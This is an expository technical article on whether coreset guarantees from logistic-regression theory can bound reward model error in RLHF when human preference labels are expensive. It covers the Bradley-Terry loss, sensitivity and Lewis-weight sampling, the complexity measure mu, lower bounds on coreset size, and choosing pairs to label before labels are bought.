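# Can coreset guarantees bound reward model error when preference labels are scarce?

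## Preference labels, reward models and coresets

A reward model is a function that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score, with higher scores for responses people would prefer. Developers train it on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label for which response an annotator preferred. They then train the language model using the scores in place of human judgment. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

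A coreset, an idea from computational geometry, is a small weighted subset of a dataset on which a training loss stays provably close to its value on the whole dataset. *Introduction to Core-sets* (Feldman, 2020) traces the term to work by Agarwal, Har-Peled and Varadarajan on covering a set of points with balls, and researchers have since built coresets for clustering, regression and classification. Reward models are also trained by minimizing a loss, and their labels are expensive, so one might label only a small coreset, train on it, and bound the resulting increase in loss. It is much less obvious that this would also bound the error in the reward, or the effect of that error on a language model optimized against it.

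### Collecting comparisons

To collect a comparison, a developer samples two responses to one prompt and shows them side by side to an annotator, who picks one. Lambert's main reason for asking for comparisons, given in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, is that people can usually tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write it themselves. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the annotator prefers the chosen response. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales that force a choice. Developers normally reduce the rating to a single bit before training.

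Responses cost almost nothing compared with labels. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the two costs. Their generator, a model with 8 billion parameters, produced about 106,000 usable conversations, each ending in two candidate responses, for $15.56. They estimated that a human label costs $1.30 to $1.55, dividing the $60,000 or more that an earlier project had paid its crowdworkers by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples it collected. Even at the low end, one human label costs as much as nearly nine thousand response pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a lower cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, which is still far more than the cost of a response pair. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes of work, and the project's team of fewer than 20 annotators finished 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would take most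 of a year.

Old labels also become less useful. According to Lambert, reward models work best when the responses being compared come from the language model being trained or a closely related one, so each new generation of models needs new labels. A fairly small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 over six weeks, and buyers often discard much of the early batches.

An AI judge can supply labels instead. Banerjee and colleagues paid one $1,052.67 to label their pairs, with 32 votes per pair, which came to about a cent a pair. Even a single vote would have cost about twice as much as the pair itself. They then trained language models directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. At every matched budget up to $1,000, the AI-labeled data did at least as well as the human-labeled data, but the gains from AI labels leveled off within a few hundred dollars. With $13,000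 of human labels, two of three models overtook their best AI-labeled versions on helpfulness, and none did on summarization. Leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, according to another chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Cheap AI labels have therefore reduced the problem of scarcity, greatly for some tasks, but haven't removed it where the goal is to match human judgment.

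### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

A reward model needs some rule that turns scores into predictions about labels. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 to rate players and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

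P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The margin is the difference between the two scores, measured in log-odds. A margin of 1 means odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. Adding a constant to every score does not change any margin, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of a reward.

The Bradley-Terry loss of a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's label. If the margin m is the preferred response's score minus the other's, the loss is −log σ(m), or log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). At margin 0, the model gives the label a probability of one half, and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. At margin 1, the probability is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. At margin −1, the model scores the rejected response higher, so the probability drops to 0.269 and the loss rises to 1.313.

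The last two losses differ by exactly 1, and in general the loss at −m exceeds the loss at m by m. A confident mistake therefore has a loss roughly equal to the size of its margin, while a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. For example, the loss is 10.00005 at margin −10 and 0.00005 at margin 10. This asymmetry causes most of the difficulty in building coresets for this loss.

Real labels are noisy enough that typical margins are probably small. Two annotators who each followed the model independently at margin 1 would agree on 61 percent of comparisons (0.731² + 0.269²). Bai and colleagues, who collected a helpfulness dataset in 2022, measured 63 percent agreement. If all disagreement came from random error, that rate would mean that about one label in four goes against the response with the higher score. This estimate is rough, since annotators may also disagree because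 their tastes differ.

Training searches for the parameters θ that minimize the total loss over all n comparisons in the pool. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of the same course that, in practice, developers take a pretrained language model, attach a layer that outputs one number at the end of the response, and usually pass over the data only once to avoid overfitting. Theorists mostly study a simpler version. They freeze the language model, treat its internal representation of a prompt and response as a fixed list of features φ(x, y), and let the score be the weighted sum θ·φ(x, y). The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) shows that reward training then becomes logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, that difference has 4,096 entries. Developers can compute it before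 paying for a label, because the label determines only its sign, which depends on which response is subtracted from which.

The Bradley-Terry model can also be wrong. It assumes one consistent ordering of the responses, and Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. This kind of error would remain even if annotators labeled the whole pool.

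### Using the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which draws N responses from the language model, scores them all, and returns the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change, but the whole procedure behaves like a new policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the new policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over responses y drawn from π, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, consider a case with two equally likely responses, one scoring higher than the other. Best-of-2 draws twice and keeps the higher-scoring response, so it returns the worse one only if both draws land on it, which has probability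 ¼. The divergence is therefore ¾ log(3/2) + ¼ log(1/2), or about 0.131. Earlier papers had treated the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of draws, as exact, and here it gives 0.193. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound. The bound can be very loose, since the true divergence in the two-response case never exceeds log 2, however large N becomes. It is close to the true divergence for long texts, where any particular response is extremely improbable. The formula grows slowly with N, from about 1.8 at N = 16 to 5.9 at N = 1,000.

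Reinforcement learning changes the language model's parameters instead. The usual objective is the expected score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy, where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Developers include this penalty because the score is only an estimate, and training without it drifts toward responses whose scores overstate their quality (overoptimization).

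### What a coreset promises

Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the Bradley-Terry loss of comparison i when the reward model has parameters θ, and let L(θ) be the sum of these losses over the pool. A subset C of the pool, with a positive weight wᵢ for each comparison in it, is a coreset with error ε if

|Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) − L(θ)| ≤ ε L(θ) for every parameter setting θ,

where the sum runs over C. This is the definition that Munteanu, Sohler and colleagues (2018), in *On Coresets for Logistic Regression*, use, and it carries over without change because logistic regression has the same loss. They also proved that some pools have no coreset much smaller than the pool itself, and that the size needed depends on a complexity number, μ.

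The phrase "for every parameter setting" does most of the work. Whoever picks the subset does not know where training will end up. If the subset's loss were misleadingly low at some θ, an optimizer would head straight for it. With the guarantee in place, a short argument rules this out. Let θ* minimize the pool's loss and let θ′ minimize the coreset's. Then

(1 − ε) L(θ′) ≤ coreset loss at θ′ ≤ coreset loss at θ* ≤ (1 + ε) L(θ*).

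So the parameters θ′ learned from the coreset have a pool loss of at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the best possible, or about 1.22 times for ε = 0.1. *Determinantal Point Processes for Coresets* (2018) mentions a weaker definition that requires accuracy only at the pool's optimum. The argument fails under that definition because it also needs the guarantee at θ′.

Five comparisons are enough to see what the weights are for. Suppose the score is θ times the length of a response, and each comparison sets a response against another that is one unit shorter. Annotators preferred the longer response four times and the shorter one once. The pool's loss is

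L(θ) = 4 log(1 + e⁻ᶿ) + log(1 + eᶿ),

and it is smallest at θ = log 4, about 1.39, where the model predicts a win for the longer response four times in five. Now keep one comparison of each kind, with weights 4 and 1. The weighted loss equals the pool's loss at every θ, so two comparisons make a perfect coreset with ε = 0. Give the same two comparisons equal weights of 2.5 and the smallest loss moves to θ = 0, where length counts for nothing. At θ = log 4 this version of the loss comes to 4.58, against a true value of 2.50. No smaller subset with equal weights can keep the ratio of four to one. A weight, as Feldman puts it, tells roughly how many of the original points each kept point represents. *Introduction to Coresets* (2019) makes the same observation about averages: an unweighted subset cannot in general match the mean of even three points on a line.

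Much of the machine learning literature uses "coreset" more loosely. Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025), in *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature*, define the task as finding a subset such that a model trained on it generalizes as well as one trained on all the data. Their definition makes weights optional and includes no ε and no condition that must hold for every parameter setting. Random samples count, as do subsets chosen for spread in feature space or for large gradients. Some of these subsets train very good models, but the evidence for them is a test score on particular data, which does not bound the loss anywhere else.

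### Too little computation, or too few labels

The weights in the five-comparison example came from the labels. Before labeling, the five pairs look alike because each has the same difference in length. Suppose the developer can afford only two labels. Whichever two pairs the developer picks, there is a 60 percent chance that both labels favor the longer response, in which case the loss keeps falling as θ grows and training never converges. Otherwise the labels split, and the fitted θ is 0. Neither outcome gives the correct value, log 4, even though a perfect coreset of two comparisons exists.

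Kong, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Subdata Selection for Measurement-Constrained Linear Regression under Model Misspecification*, distinguish two situations that this example conflates. In the first, every label is known and computation is the bottleneck, so training on a subset saves time. In the second, there are many unlabeled items and a budget for only a few measurements, so someone has to choose the items before seeing any outcome. Most subsampling methods address the first situation. Kong and colleagues observe that standard coreset constructions typically need the outcomes to form the subset.

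Reward modeling can be short of computation or of labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 comparisons, 1.8 percent of a curated pool of 16 million, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The pool was already labeled, so using a subset saved computation. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) addresses the shortage of labels by choosing which two responses to compare for each prompt before asking a judge, in its experiments a large language model, for the label. If a coreset theorem requires all n comparisons to be labeled before m of them are selected, it does not reduce the number of labels needed, however small m is.

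### Four links

Getting from a handful of labels to a statement about a policy takes four steps, and no published theorem seems to cover them all.

1. Labels to pool loss. Training on m labeled comparisons has to give nearly the loss that all n would have given, including the n − m whose labels nobody has seen.

2. Pool loss to reward. A small difference in loss has to force a small difference in scores. This is doubtful where margins are large: raising a correct margin from 5 to 10 lowers the loss by less than 0.007 and doubles the margin.

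3. Reward on the pool to reward on new responses. Comparisons constrain only those parameters that change some margin in the pool. If the two responses in every pair happen to be equally polite, the labels leave the value of politeness open, and a later response may differ in exactly that.

4. Reward to policy. Optimization seeks out high scores, so an average error over typical responses can hide the one that matters. Suppose the reward model is accurate except on one response in a thousand, to which it wrongly gives the top score. Best-of-16 returns such a response 1.6 percent of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns one 63 percent of the time.

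## Weighted sampling for a linear reward model when every pair is labeled

Coreset theory has the most to offer the linear reward model, with its fixed features φ(x, y) and score θ·φ(x, y). Write zᵢ for the features of the preferred response in comparison i minus the features of the rejected one. The margin is then zᵢ·θ, and the Bradley-Terry loss of the comparison is

ℓᵢ(θ) = log(1 + exp(−zᵢ·θ)).

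This is the logistic regression loss for a data point zᵢ. Papers on logistic regression usually start from a row of data and a separate label of +1 or −1, but only their product enters the loss. *Coresets for Classification* (Mai, Musco and Rao, 2021) therefore multiplies each row by its label, and zᵢ already has that form. Any coreset theorem for logistic regression with d features thus holds for a linear reward model with d features. The one difference is that logistic regression often adds a constant, called the intercept, to every prediction. A reward model has no intercept because a constant added to every score cancels in the margin.

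The developer has all n labels in this setting, so a coreset saves only computation.

### Sampling by sensitivity

Uniform random sampling, the obvious way to shrink a pool, fails when a few comparisons can account for much of the loss. An example adapted from Munteanu and colleagues has one feature, length, and 20,002 comparisons. In 20,000 of them, annotators preferred a response that was one unit shorter. In the other two, they preferred a response that was 10,000 units longer. The gradients from the two groups cancel at θ = 0, so the pool's loss is smallest there. A uniform sample of 1,000 comparisons misses both of the 10,000-unit comparisons about 90 percent of the time. Every comparison in such a sample favors the shorter response, so training drives θ toward minus infinity, and the loss on the two missing comparisons grows without bound.

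Sensitivity sampling gives such comparisons a higher chance of selection. The sensitivity of comparison i is the largest share of the pool's loss that it accounts for at any parameter setting:

ςᵢ = sup over θ of ℓᵢ(θ) / L(θ).

Huggins, Campbell and Broderick (2016), in *Coresets for Scalable Bayesian Logistic Regression*, brought this idea to logistic regression. The procedure has four steps.

1. Compute an upper bound sᵢ on each sensitivity, since finding the exact value is usually as hard as training the model.
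2. Add the bounds together to get S.
3. Draw m comparisons independently, picking comparison i with probability pᵢ = sᵢ/S each time.
4. Give each draw the weight 1/(m pᵢ).

These weights make the expected loss of the sample equal to L(θ) at every θ. They also limit the effect of any one draw. Because ℓᵢ(θ) is at most sᵢ L(θ), a draw of comparison i adds at most (S/m) L(θ) to the weighted loss, which is a small fraction of L(θ) when m is much larger than S. About S/ε² draws give an accurate estimate at one fixed θ, and accuracy at every θ simultaneously takes roughly d times as many. The factor of d comes from the VC dimension, a measure of how many different ways the model can divide the comparisons into those with high loss and those with low loss.

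In the earlier example of five comparisons, annotators preferred the longer response four times and the shorter one once. As θ grows, the contrary comparison accounts for nearly all of the loss, so its sensitivity is 1. As θ goes to minus infinity, the other four each account for nearly a quarter of the loss, so each has sensitivity ¼. The total S is 2, and half of the draws go to the contrary comparison. If the pool held a thousand copies of each comparison, S would still be 2, and no more draws would be needed.

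### Pools that no coreset can compress

The total can be much larger. Huggins and colleagues proved that every comparison in a pool can have a sensitivity of 1, even when all the vectors zᵢ point in nearly the same direction. This happens if, for each comparison, some θ gets that comparison wrong and all the others right. Scaling up that θ makes the one mistake account for almost the whole loss. Vectors drawn at random in high dimensions often have this property. Huggins and colleagues avoided the problem by restricting θ to a ball of radius R, but their bound on the average sensitivity grows exponentially with R.

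High sensitivities rule out only one method, but Munteanu and colleagues ruled out every method with an argument about two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a string of n bits. Bob wants to read bit i, but Alice doesn't know i. For each bit j that equals 1, she puts a point labeled +1 at position j/n along an arc of a circle. She sends Bob a coreset of these points, and he adds a point labeled −1 just inside the arc at bit i's position.

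If bit i is 0, a straight line can separate Bob's point from all of Alice's, and the loss can be made arbitrarily close to zero. If bit i is 1, a line that cuts off Bob's point also cuts off Alice's point right behind it, so at least one point is on the wrong side and the loss is at least log 2. Bob could use a coreset accurate to within any finite factor to determine which case he is in, so the coreset must encode all n bits of Alice's string. Each point takes about log n bits to write down, so the coreset needs about n/log n points. This holds even if the coreset may include points from outside the pool.

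The points have only two dimensions, but the separating line needs an intercept. A linear reward model can reproduce the construction with a third feature that differs by the same amount in every pair, to serve as the intercept.

### The complexity measure μ

Alice's pool is incompressible because its loss can approach zero, and a coreset must then match a vanishing quantity to within a fixed percentage. Munteanu and colleagues introduced the number μ to measure how far a pool is from this situation. For a given θ, let M⁺(θ) be the total margin of the comparisons that θ orders correctly, and M⁻(θ) the total size of the margins that it gets wrong. Then

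μ = sup over θ of M⁺(θ) / M⁻(θ).

Replacing θ by −θ swaps the two totals, so μ is at least 1. If some θ orders every comparison correctly, the pool is separable and μ is infinite. The pool of five comparisons has μ = 4.

A finite μ keeps the loss away from zero. Each wrongly ordered comparison has a loss at least as large as its margin, so

L(θ) ≥ M⁻(θ) ≥ (M⁺(θ) + M⁻(θ)) / (1 + μ).

Mai and colleagues also showed that L(θ) is at least a constant times n/μ.

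To get a rough idea of μ for preference data, suppose labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and every margin has size c under the true parameters. The odds that a label agrees with the scores are eᶜ to 1, so M⁺/M⁻ at the true parameters is about eᶜ, and μ is at least that large. For c = 1, this lower bound is about 2.7. Noisy human labels are therefore compatible with a small μ, and cleaner labels raise it. If an AI judge agreed with a linear score on 99 percent of pairs, all with equal margins, μ would be at least 99.

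Scarcity also increases μ. If the vectors zᵢ are linearly independent, which is possible only when n ≤ d, some θ gives every comparison a margin of exactly 1, so the pool is separable no matter how annotators labeled it. With 4,096 features, a pool of 4,000 comparisons will usually be separable and so have an infinite μ, in which case the coreset bounds based on μ give no guarantee.

Munteanu and colleagues conjectured that μ is hard to compute and gave an approximation that is accurate only to within a factor that grows with d. Dexter, Drineas and Khanna disproved the conjecture in *The Space Complexity of Approximating Logistic Loss* (2024). Multiplying θ by a positive constant does not change the ratio M⁺/M⁻, so one can fix M⁺ + M⁻ and find the θ that splits it most unevenly. This is a linear program with 2n variables and 4n constraints, and its solution gives μ exactly whenever μ is finite.

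The program still requires a lot of computation. For a network-intrusion dataset of about 100,000 rows, Dexter and colleagues considered the full calculation intractable, so they used a subsample of 16,384 rows and warned that subsampling may bias the answer. On synthetic data, the older method's upper and lower bounds were very loose. Both methods need every label, so a developer cannot compute μ for a pool before labeling it.

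### Lewis weights

Sensitivity sampling needs upper bounds that a computer can find quickly. Munteanu and colleagues took theirs from leverage scores. The leverage score of comparison i is the largest share of the sum of squared margins that it accounts for at any θ:

hᵢ = sup over θ of (zᵢ·θ)² / Σⱼ (zⱼ·θ)².

Leverage scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most d. They suit squared losses, but the Bradley-Terry loss grows only linearly as a margin becomes more wrong. The sum of absolute margins is a better match for this loss, and the square root of a comparison's leverage score, √hᵢ, is an upper bound on its share of that sum. But these square roots can add up to as much as √(nd), which grows with the pool size n.

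Munteanu and colleagues mixed square-root leverage sampling with uniform sampling and got a coreset of about √n · d^(3/2) μ/ε² comparisons. Repeating the procedure on its own output about log log n times reduced the dependence on n to logarithmic factors, but the resulting size, about d³μ³/ε⁴, grows faster with d, μ and 1/ε.

Mai and colleagues used Lewis weights instead, which do for absolute values what leverage scores do for squares. They are the unique positive numbers τ₁, …, τₙ that satisfy

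τᵢ² = zᵢᵀ (Σⱼ zⱼzⱼᵀ / τⱼ)⁻¹ zᵢ for every i.

Dividing each row zᵢ by the square root of its Lewis weight gives rows whose leverage scores are the Lewis weights. The weights therefore add up to at most d, however large the pool. Because each weight depends on all the others, the usual algorithm starts with a guess, computes leverage scores for the rescaled rows, updates the weights and repeats. Mai and colleagues ran 20 rounds and reported that about five are enough in practice. Flipping the sign of a row does not change the weights, so they do not depend on the labels, which will matter once labels cost money.

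With a single feature, a comparison's Lewis weight is its share of the total absolute difference. In the pool of 20,002 comparisons, the two wide pairs have a weight of ¼ each, and the others have a weight of 1/40,000 each. Lewis sampling would take half its draws from the two comparisons that uniform sampling usually misses.

Lewis weights fit the Bradley-Terry loss because, for any margin t,

log(1 + e⁻ᵗ) = max(0, −t) + log(1 + e^(−|t|)).

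The term max(0, −t) is zero for correct margins and grows linearly for wrong ones. The remaining term never exceeds log 2. Cohen and Peng proved in 2015 that about d/ε² draws by Lewis weight preserve the sum of absolute margins at every θ, to within a factor of 1 ± ε. Since max(0, −t) never changes faster than t, a standard inequality implies that its sampling error is at most a constant factor larger than that of the absolute margins. A uniform sample is enough for the bounded term, so Mai and colleagues drew each comparison with probability proportional to the larger of τᵢ and 1/n.

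The resulting error is at most ε(S + n), where S is the sum of absolute margins. Since L(θ) is at least a constant times (S + n)/μ, replacing ε with roughly ε/μ bounds the error by a fraction ε of the loss, which gives a true coreset. The number of draws scales as 1/ε², so this substitution multiplies it by μ², for a size of about dμ²/ε².

Munteanu and Omlor (2024), in *Optimal bounds for $\ell_p$ sensitivity sampling via $\ell_2$ augmentation*, removed one factor of μ by analyzing max(0, −t) without first bounding it by absolute margins. They set each comparison's sampling probability by adding its largest possible share of the absolute margins, its leverage score, and a uniform term. They proved that sampling by shares of absolute margins alone can require about d^(3/2) draws even to preserve the sum of absolute margins, and that adding leverage scores reduces this to about d. For the logistic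 loss, the sample size is about dμ/ε².

### How large the coreset has to be

In the worst case, coresets can't be made much smaller. Dexter and colleagues constructed pools with μ at most 4 for which any coreset must contain about d/ε² comparisons. Their proof uses very large θ, where the loss is almost exactly the total of the wrong margins, so approximating the loss also approximates that total, and from it the sum of absolute margins. Earlier work showed that storing this sum for every θ takes about d/ε² bits.

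They also proved that, for a fixed ε, any summary of the loss, coreset or not, needs about dμ bits. They encoded a string of bits in the lengths of nearly perpendicular rows, with full length for a 1 and half length for a 0. When θ points along one row, that row accounts for most of the loss, so even an approximation within a factor of 2 is enough to recover the bit. Woodruff and Yasuda had found a similar dependence on μ in *Online Lewis Weight Sampling* (2022), but only for mergeable coresets, which remain valid when combined with coresets of other data. When Dexter and colleagues wrote, it was still unknown whether the size must grow as dμ/ε², with all three factors at once.

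The table below gives the sizes for μ = 4 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms. The larger d is the number of features in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

| Result | Size | d = 50 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munteanu and colleagues, upper bound | d³μ³/ε⁴ | 80 billion | 44 quadrillion |
| Mai and colleagues, upper bound | dμ²/ε² | 80,000 | 6.6 million |
| Munteanu and Omlor, upper bound | dμ/ε² | 20,000 | 1.6 million |
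| Dexter and colleagues, lower bound for constant μ | d/ε² | 5,000 | 410,000 |

Six years of work thus reduced the size by a factor of four million at d = 50. But 1.6 million comparisons is still far more than most developers could afford to have people label, and a coreset must be smaller than its pool to save anything. With 50 features, reducing a pool of 100,000 comparisons to 20,000 would be useful.

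Munteanu and Omlor's bound also contains the cube of a logarithm, omitted above. This factor is about 600 for d = 50 if the construction may fail one time in ten, and it raises the required sample size from 20,000 to 12 million, before an unspecified constant. They also define μ slightly differently, dividing the total margin by the margin on one side, which adds 1 to μ and increases the sample size by another quarter. Taken literally, the theorem guarantees no compression for any human-labeled pool of ordinary size. It is still useful for showing that the required size grows linearly with the number of features and with μ, but does not grow with the size of the pool.

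### Adding a penalty on large parameters

Regularization, which adds a penalty for large parameters to the training loss, also keeps the loss away from zero. Suppose the penalized loss is L(θ) + n^κ R(θ), where κ is between 0 and 1 and R(θ) is the length of θ, its squared length, or the sum of its absolute entries. *On Coresets for Regularized Loss Minimization* (Curtin, Im and colleagues, 2019) proves that if no vector zᵢ is longer than 1, a uniform sample of about n^(1−κ) d/ε² comparisons is a coreset for this loss. The result does not involve μ, so it also covers separable pools.

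The penalty limits the size of θ. With n = 100,000, κ = ½ and the squared length, the penalty is 316‖θ‖². The penalized loss at θ = 0 is n log 2, or about 69,300. The best θ has a penalized loss no higher than this, so ‖θ‖² is at most 219 and no margin exceeds 15. A single comparison can then add only about 15 to the loss, so leaving it out of the sample causes little error. At larger θ, the penalty makes up a large part of the total, and it is exactly the same for the sample as for the full data.

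With d = 50 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 1.6 million draws from a pool of 100,000. The coreset would be smaller than the pool only if the pool had more than 25 million comparisons. More careful sampling cannot reduce the dependence on n much. Curtin and colleagues showed that some pools have no coreset smaller than about n^((1−κ)/5), and Mai and colleagues raised this lower limit to n^(1−κ), up to logarithms.

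Alishahi, Munteanu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Optimal Dimension-Free Sampling for Regularized Classification* that the factor d can be avoided. For the logistic loss, about n^(1−κ)/ε² draws are enough when the penalty is the squared length or the sum of absolute entries, and about n^(2(1−κ))/ε² when it is the plain length. They also proved lower bounds that match both numbers up to logarithmic factors. Uniform sampling still works if the vectors zᵢ have bounded length. Otherwise, it is mixed with sampling in proportion to length. In the example with 100,000 comparisons and a squared penalty, the new size is about 32,000 for any number of features, which at d = 4,096 is one fiftieth of the size based on μ. However, the 32,000 leaves out the logarithmic factors in the new bound, which would multiply it by more than 300.

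A stronger penalty allows a smaller sample but also restricts the reward model. As κ approaches 1, the sample size stops depending on n. By the same calculation as before, ‖θ‖² is then at most log 2, so no margin can exceed 0.83. The model then cannot predict any preference with more than 70 percent confidence, however consistent the labels are.

### Experiments on labeled data

The theoretical sizes are so pessimistic that experiments are a better guide to how well these methods work. Mai and colleagues tested Lewis sampling on three public datasets that Munteanu and colleagues had used in 2018, none of which contains preferences.

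| Dataset | Task | Rows | Features | Estimated μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | Predict the type of tree in a forest | 581,012 | 54 | 1.86 |
| Webb Spam | Detect spam web pages | 350,000 | 127 | 4.39 |
| KDD Cup '99 | Detect network intrusions | 494,021 | 41 | 35.18 |

The estimates of μ come from the 2018 approximation, so they are better for ranking the datasets than as exact values.

Mai and colleagues compared Lewis sampling with square-root leverage sampling, uniform sampling, and a method that compresses the data into random combinations of rows. They ran each experiment 100 times, each time training on the subset and measuring how far the full dataset's loss at the resulting parameters was above its minimum. They tested the logistic loss and the hinge loss, a similar function used in support vector machines, with and without a penalty of half the squared length of θ.

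KDD Cup '99 had the largest μ of the datasets and the least uniform Lewis weights, and Lewis sampling beat every other method on it for both losses, with and without the penalty. On Covertype and Webb Spam, Lewis sampling matched square-root leverage sampling or did slightly worse. It typically beat uniform sampling by a wide margin, but with the penalty, uniform sampling did relatively well on these two datasets when the samples were very small. If noisy human preferences do have a μ of around 3 or 4, they would resemble these two datasets more than KDD Cup '99, and a developer who uses a penalty might lose little by sampling uniformly.

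The 2018 experiments show that the methods can do much better than their guarantees. Munteanu and colleagues drew between 1,405 and 30,877 rows from KDD Cup '99. Under square-root leverage sampling, the excess loss never exceeded 22 percent and quickly fell below 4 percent as the sample grew. Under uniform sampling and a version of Huggins and colleagues' method, it stayed above 15 percent. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 4 percent requires an ε of about 0.02, which makes dμ/ε² 3.8 million rows, more than seven times the whole dataset. Part of the gap exists because the experiments checked the loss only at the parameters that training found, while a coreset must be accurate at every θ.

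*Improving Model Classification by Optimizing the Training Dataset* (Tukan, Mualem and colleagues at the data company DataHeroes, 2025) reports that training on a coreset often gives much worse classification scores than training on all the data, even though the coreset approximates the training loss well. The paper attributes this to two problems. Sampling tends to pick the same few high-probability rows repeatedly, which makes the subset less varied, and allotting the sample in proportion to class size can leave too few examples of a rare class. Repeated draws can affect preference data in the same way. Class imbalance has no direct counterpart in preference data, because the order of responses in a pair is arbitrary, but a rare kind of prompt could be underrepresented for much the same reason.

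## Choosing the pairs before paying for labels

A developer who has to pay for every label can still use leverage scores and Lewis weights, because neither depends on the labels. A label only decides whether the difference between the two responses' features, or its negative, enters the loss as zᵢ. The leverage score of comparison i is equal to

hᵢ = zᵢᵀ (Σⱼ zⱼzⱼᵀ)⁻¹ zᵢ.

Reversing the sign of a row leaves its product zⱼzⱼᵀ unchanged, so the sum inside the inverse stays the same. If the reversed row is zᵢ itself, the factors on either side of the inverse both change sign, which cancels out. The equation for Lewis weights has the same form, so reversing signs doesn't change them either.

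The developer can therefore subtract the features in either order, compute the weights, draw m pairs, and pay for only those m labels. Mai and colleagues point out that this label-blind selection makes their method suitable for active learning, which means choosing which items to label. Munteanu and Omlor's sampling probabilities don't depend on signs either, so their smaller sample size, about dμ/ε², also applies when the developer buys labels after the draw.

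The theorems still hold when the developer chooses pairs before labeling them, because a label has a limited effect on the loss. Reversing a label changes the margin from t to −t and the Bradley-Terry loss by exactly |t|, and Lewis weights already account for the size of each margin. Annotators can label the pool in any way, as long as their labels don't depend on which pairs the developer draws.

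### A sample size that depends on hidden labels

The developer still has to decide how many labels to buy, and the bounds contain μ, the largest ratio of correctly ordered to wrongly ordered margin. Take five pairs that each differ by one unit of length. μ is 1.5 if annotators split three to two, 4 if they split four to one, and infinite if they all agree. The Lewis weights are one fifth each in all three cases, so the developer can't use them to tell which case applies.

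One way around this is to accept a guarantee that doesn't depend on μ. With about d/ε² labels, the error stays below ε(S + n) at every θ, where S is the sum of absolute margins, which doesn't depend on the labels. This guarantee is weaker than it may look. If every margin has size 1, then S = n, and ε = 0.1 allows an error of 0.2 per comparison, while the loss is only about 0.58 when labels follow the model. Reducing the error to a tenth of the loss would take about 12 times as many labels.

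Another option is to estimate μ from a pilot sample. From Mai and colleagues' theorem, one can derive that with about d/ε² labels, the weighted sample estimates the total wrong margin at every θ to within ε times the total margin, and the total margin itself to within a factor of 1 ± ε. The estimated share of margin that θ gets wrong is then accurate to within about 2ε. The smallest such share over all θ is 1/(1 + μ), so the pilot estimates 1/(1 + μ) to the same accuracy.

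If μ is 4, the share is 0.2, and the pilot needs an ε below 0.1 to distinguish it from zero. That takes about 5,000 labels for 50 features and 410,000 for 4,096 features, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The number of labels grows with the square of μ, so learning that μ is small enough for a coreset takes about as many labels as Mai and colleagues' coreset. If the pilot sample is separable, it shows only that μ is large or infinite.

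### At least d + 1 labels

A coreset needs more comparisons than the reward model has features, however the developer picks the pairs. To prove this, suppose the pool has a finite μ and its vectors zᵢ span all d dimensions, and take any m ≤ d comparisons from it, with any positive weights.

If the m vectors are linearly independent, some θ gives each of them a margin of 1, whatever their labels. Scaling that θ by t makes the loss on the sample equal to its total weight times log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which goes to zero as t grows. The sampled comparisons alone contribute mt to the pool's total absolute margin. Since μ is finite, at least a fraction 1/(1 + μ) of that total must come from comparisons the scaled θ gets wrong, so the pool's loss is at least mt/(1 + μ). With m = 50, μ = 4 and t = 10, the pool's loss is at least 100, while the sample's loss is about 0.00005 times its total weight.

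If the m vectors are linearly dependent, some direction is orthogonal to all of them. Moving θ in that direction changes no margin in the sample, so the sample's loss stays constant while the pool's loss grows without limit. Either way, the error eventually exceeds any fixed fraction below 1 of the pool's loss.

A coreset therefore needs at least d + 1 comparisons, even if all the labels are known. In practice it needs more, because the sample must itself be non-separable. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that if each label were random, with both outcomes equally likely, a sample of 2d comparisons would be separable half the time, provided any d of its vectors were linearly independent. When labels carry information about a linear score, samples tend to remain separable at larger sizes.

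For a linear reward model on top of a language model, d is the width of the final layer. With the 4,096 features of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the minimum is 4,097 labels. These would cost about $5,300 to $6,400 at the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimated, and would take the Skywork annotators up to two weeks. Many developers could afford this, but the known guarantees multiply d by factors such as μ/ε², and that many labels would be much harder to afford. A developer with a budget of 1,000 labels cannot have a coreset for this loss without using fewer features or limiting the size of θ.

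### Near-optimal fits

A coreset approximates the loss on the whole pool at every θ, which is more than training needs. In most research on label costs, the goal is only to fit a θ whose loss on the pool is at most 1 + ε times the minimum.

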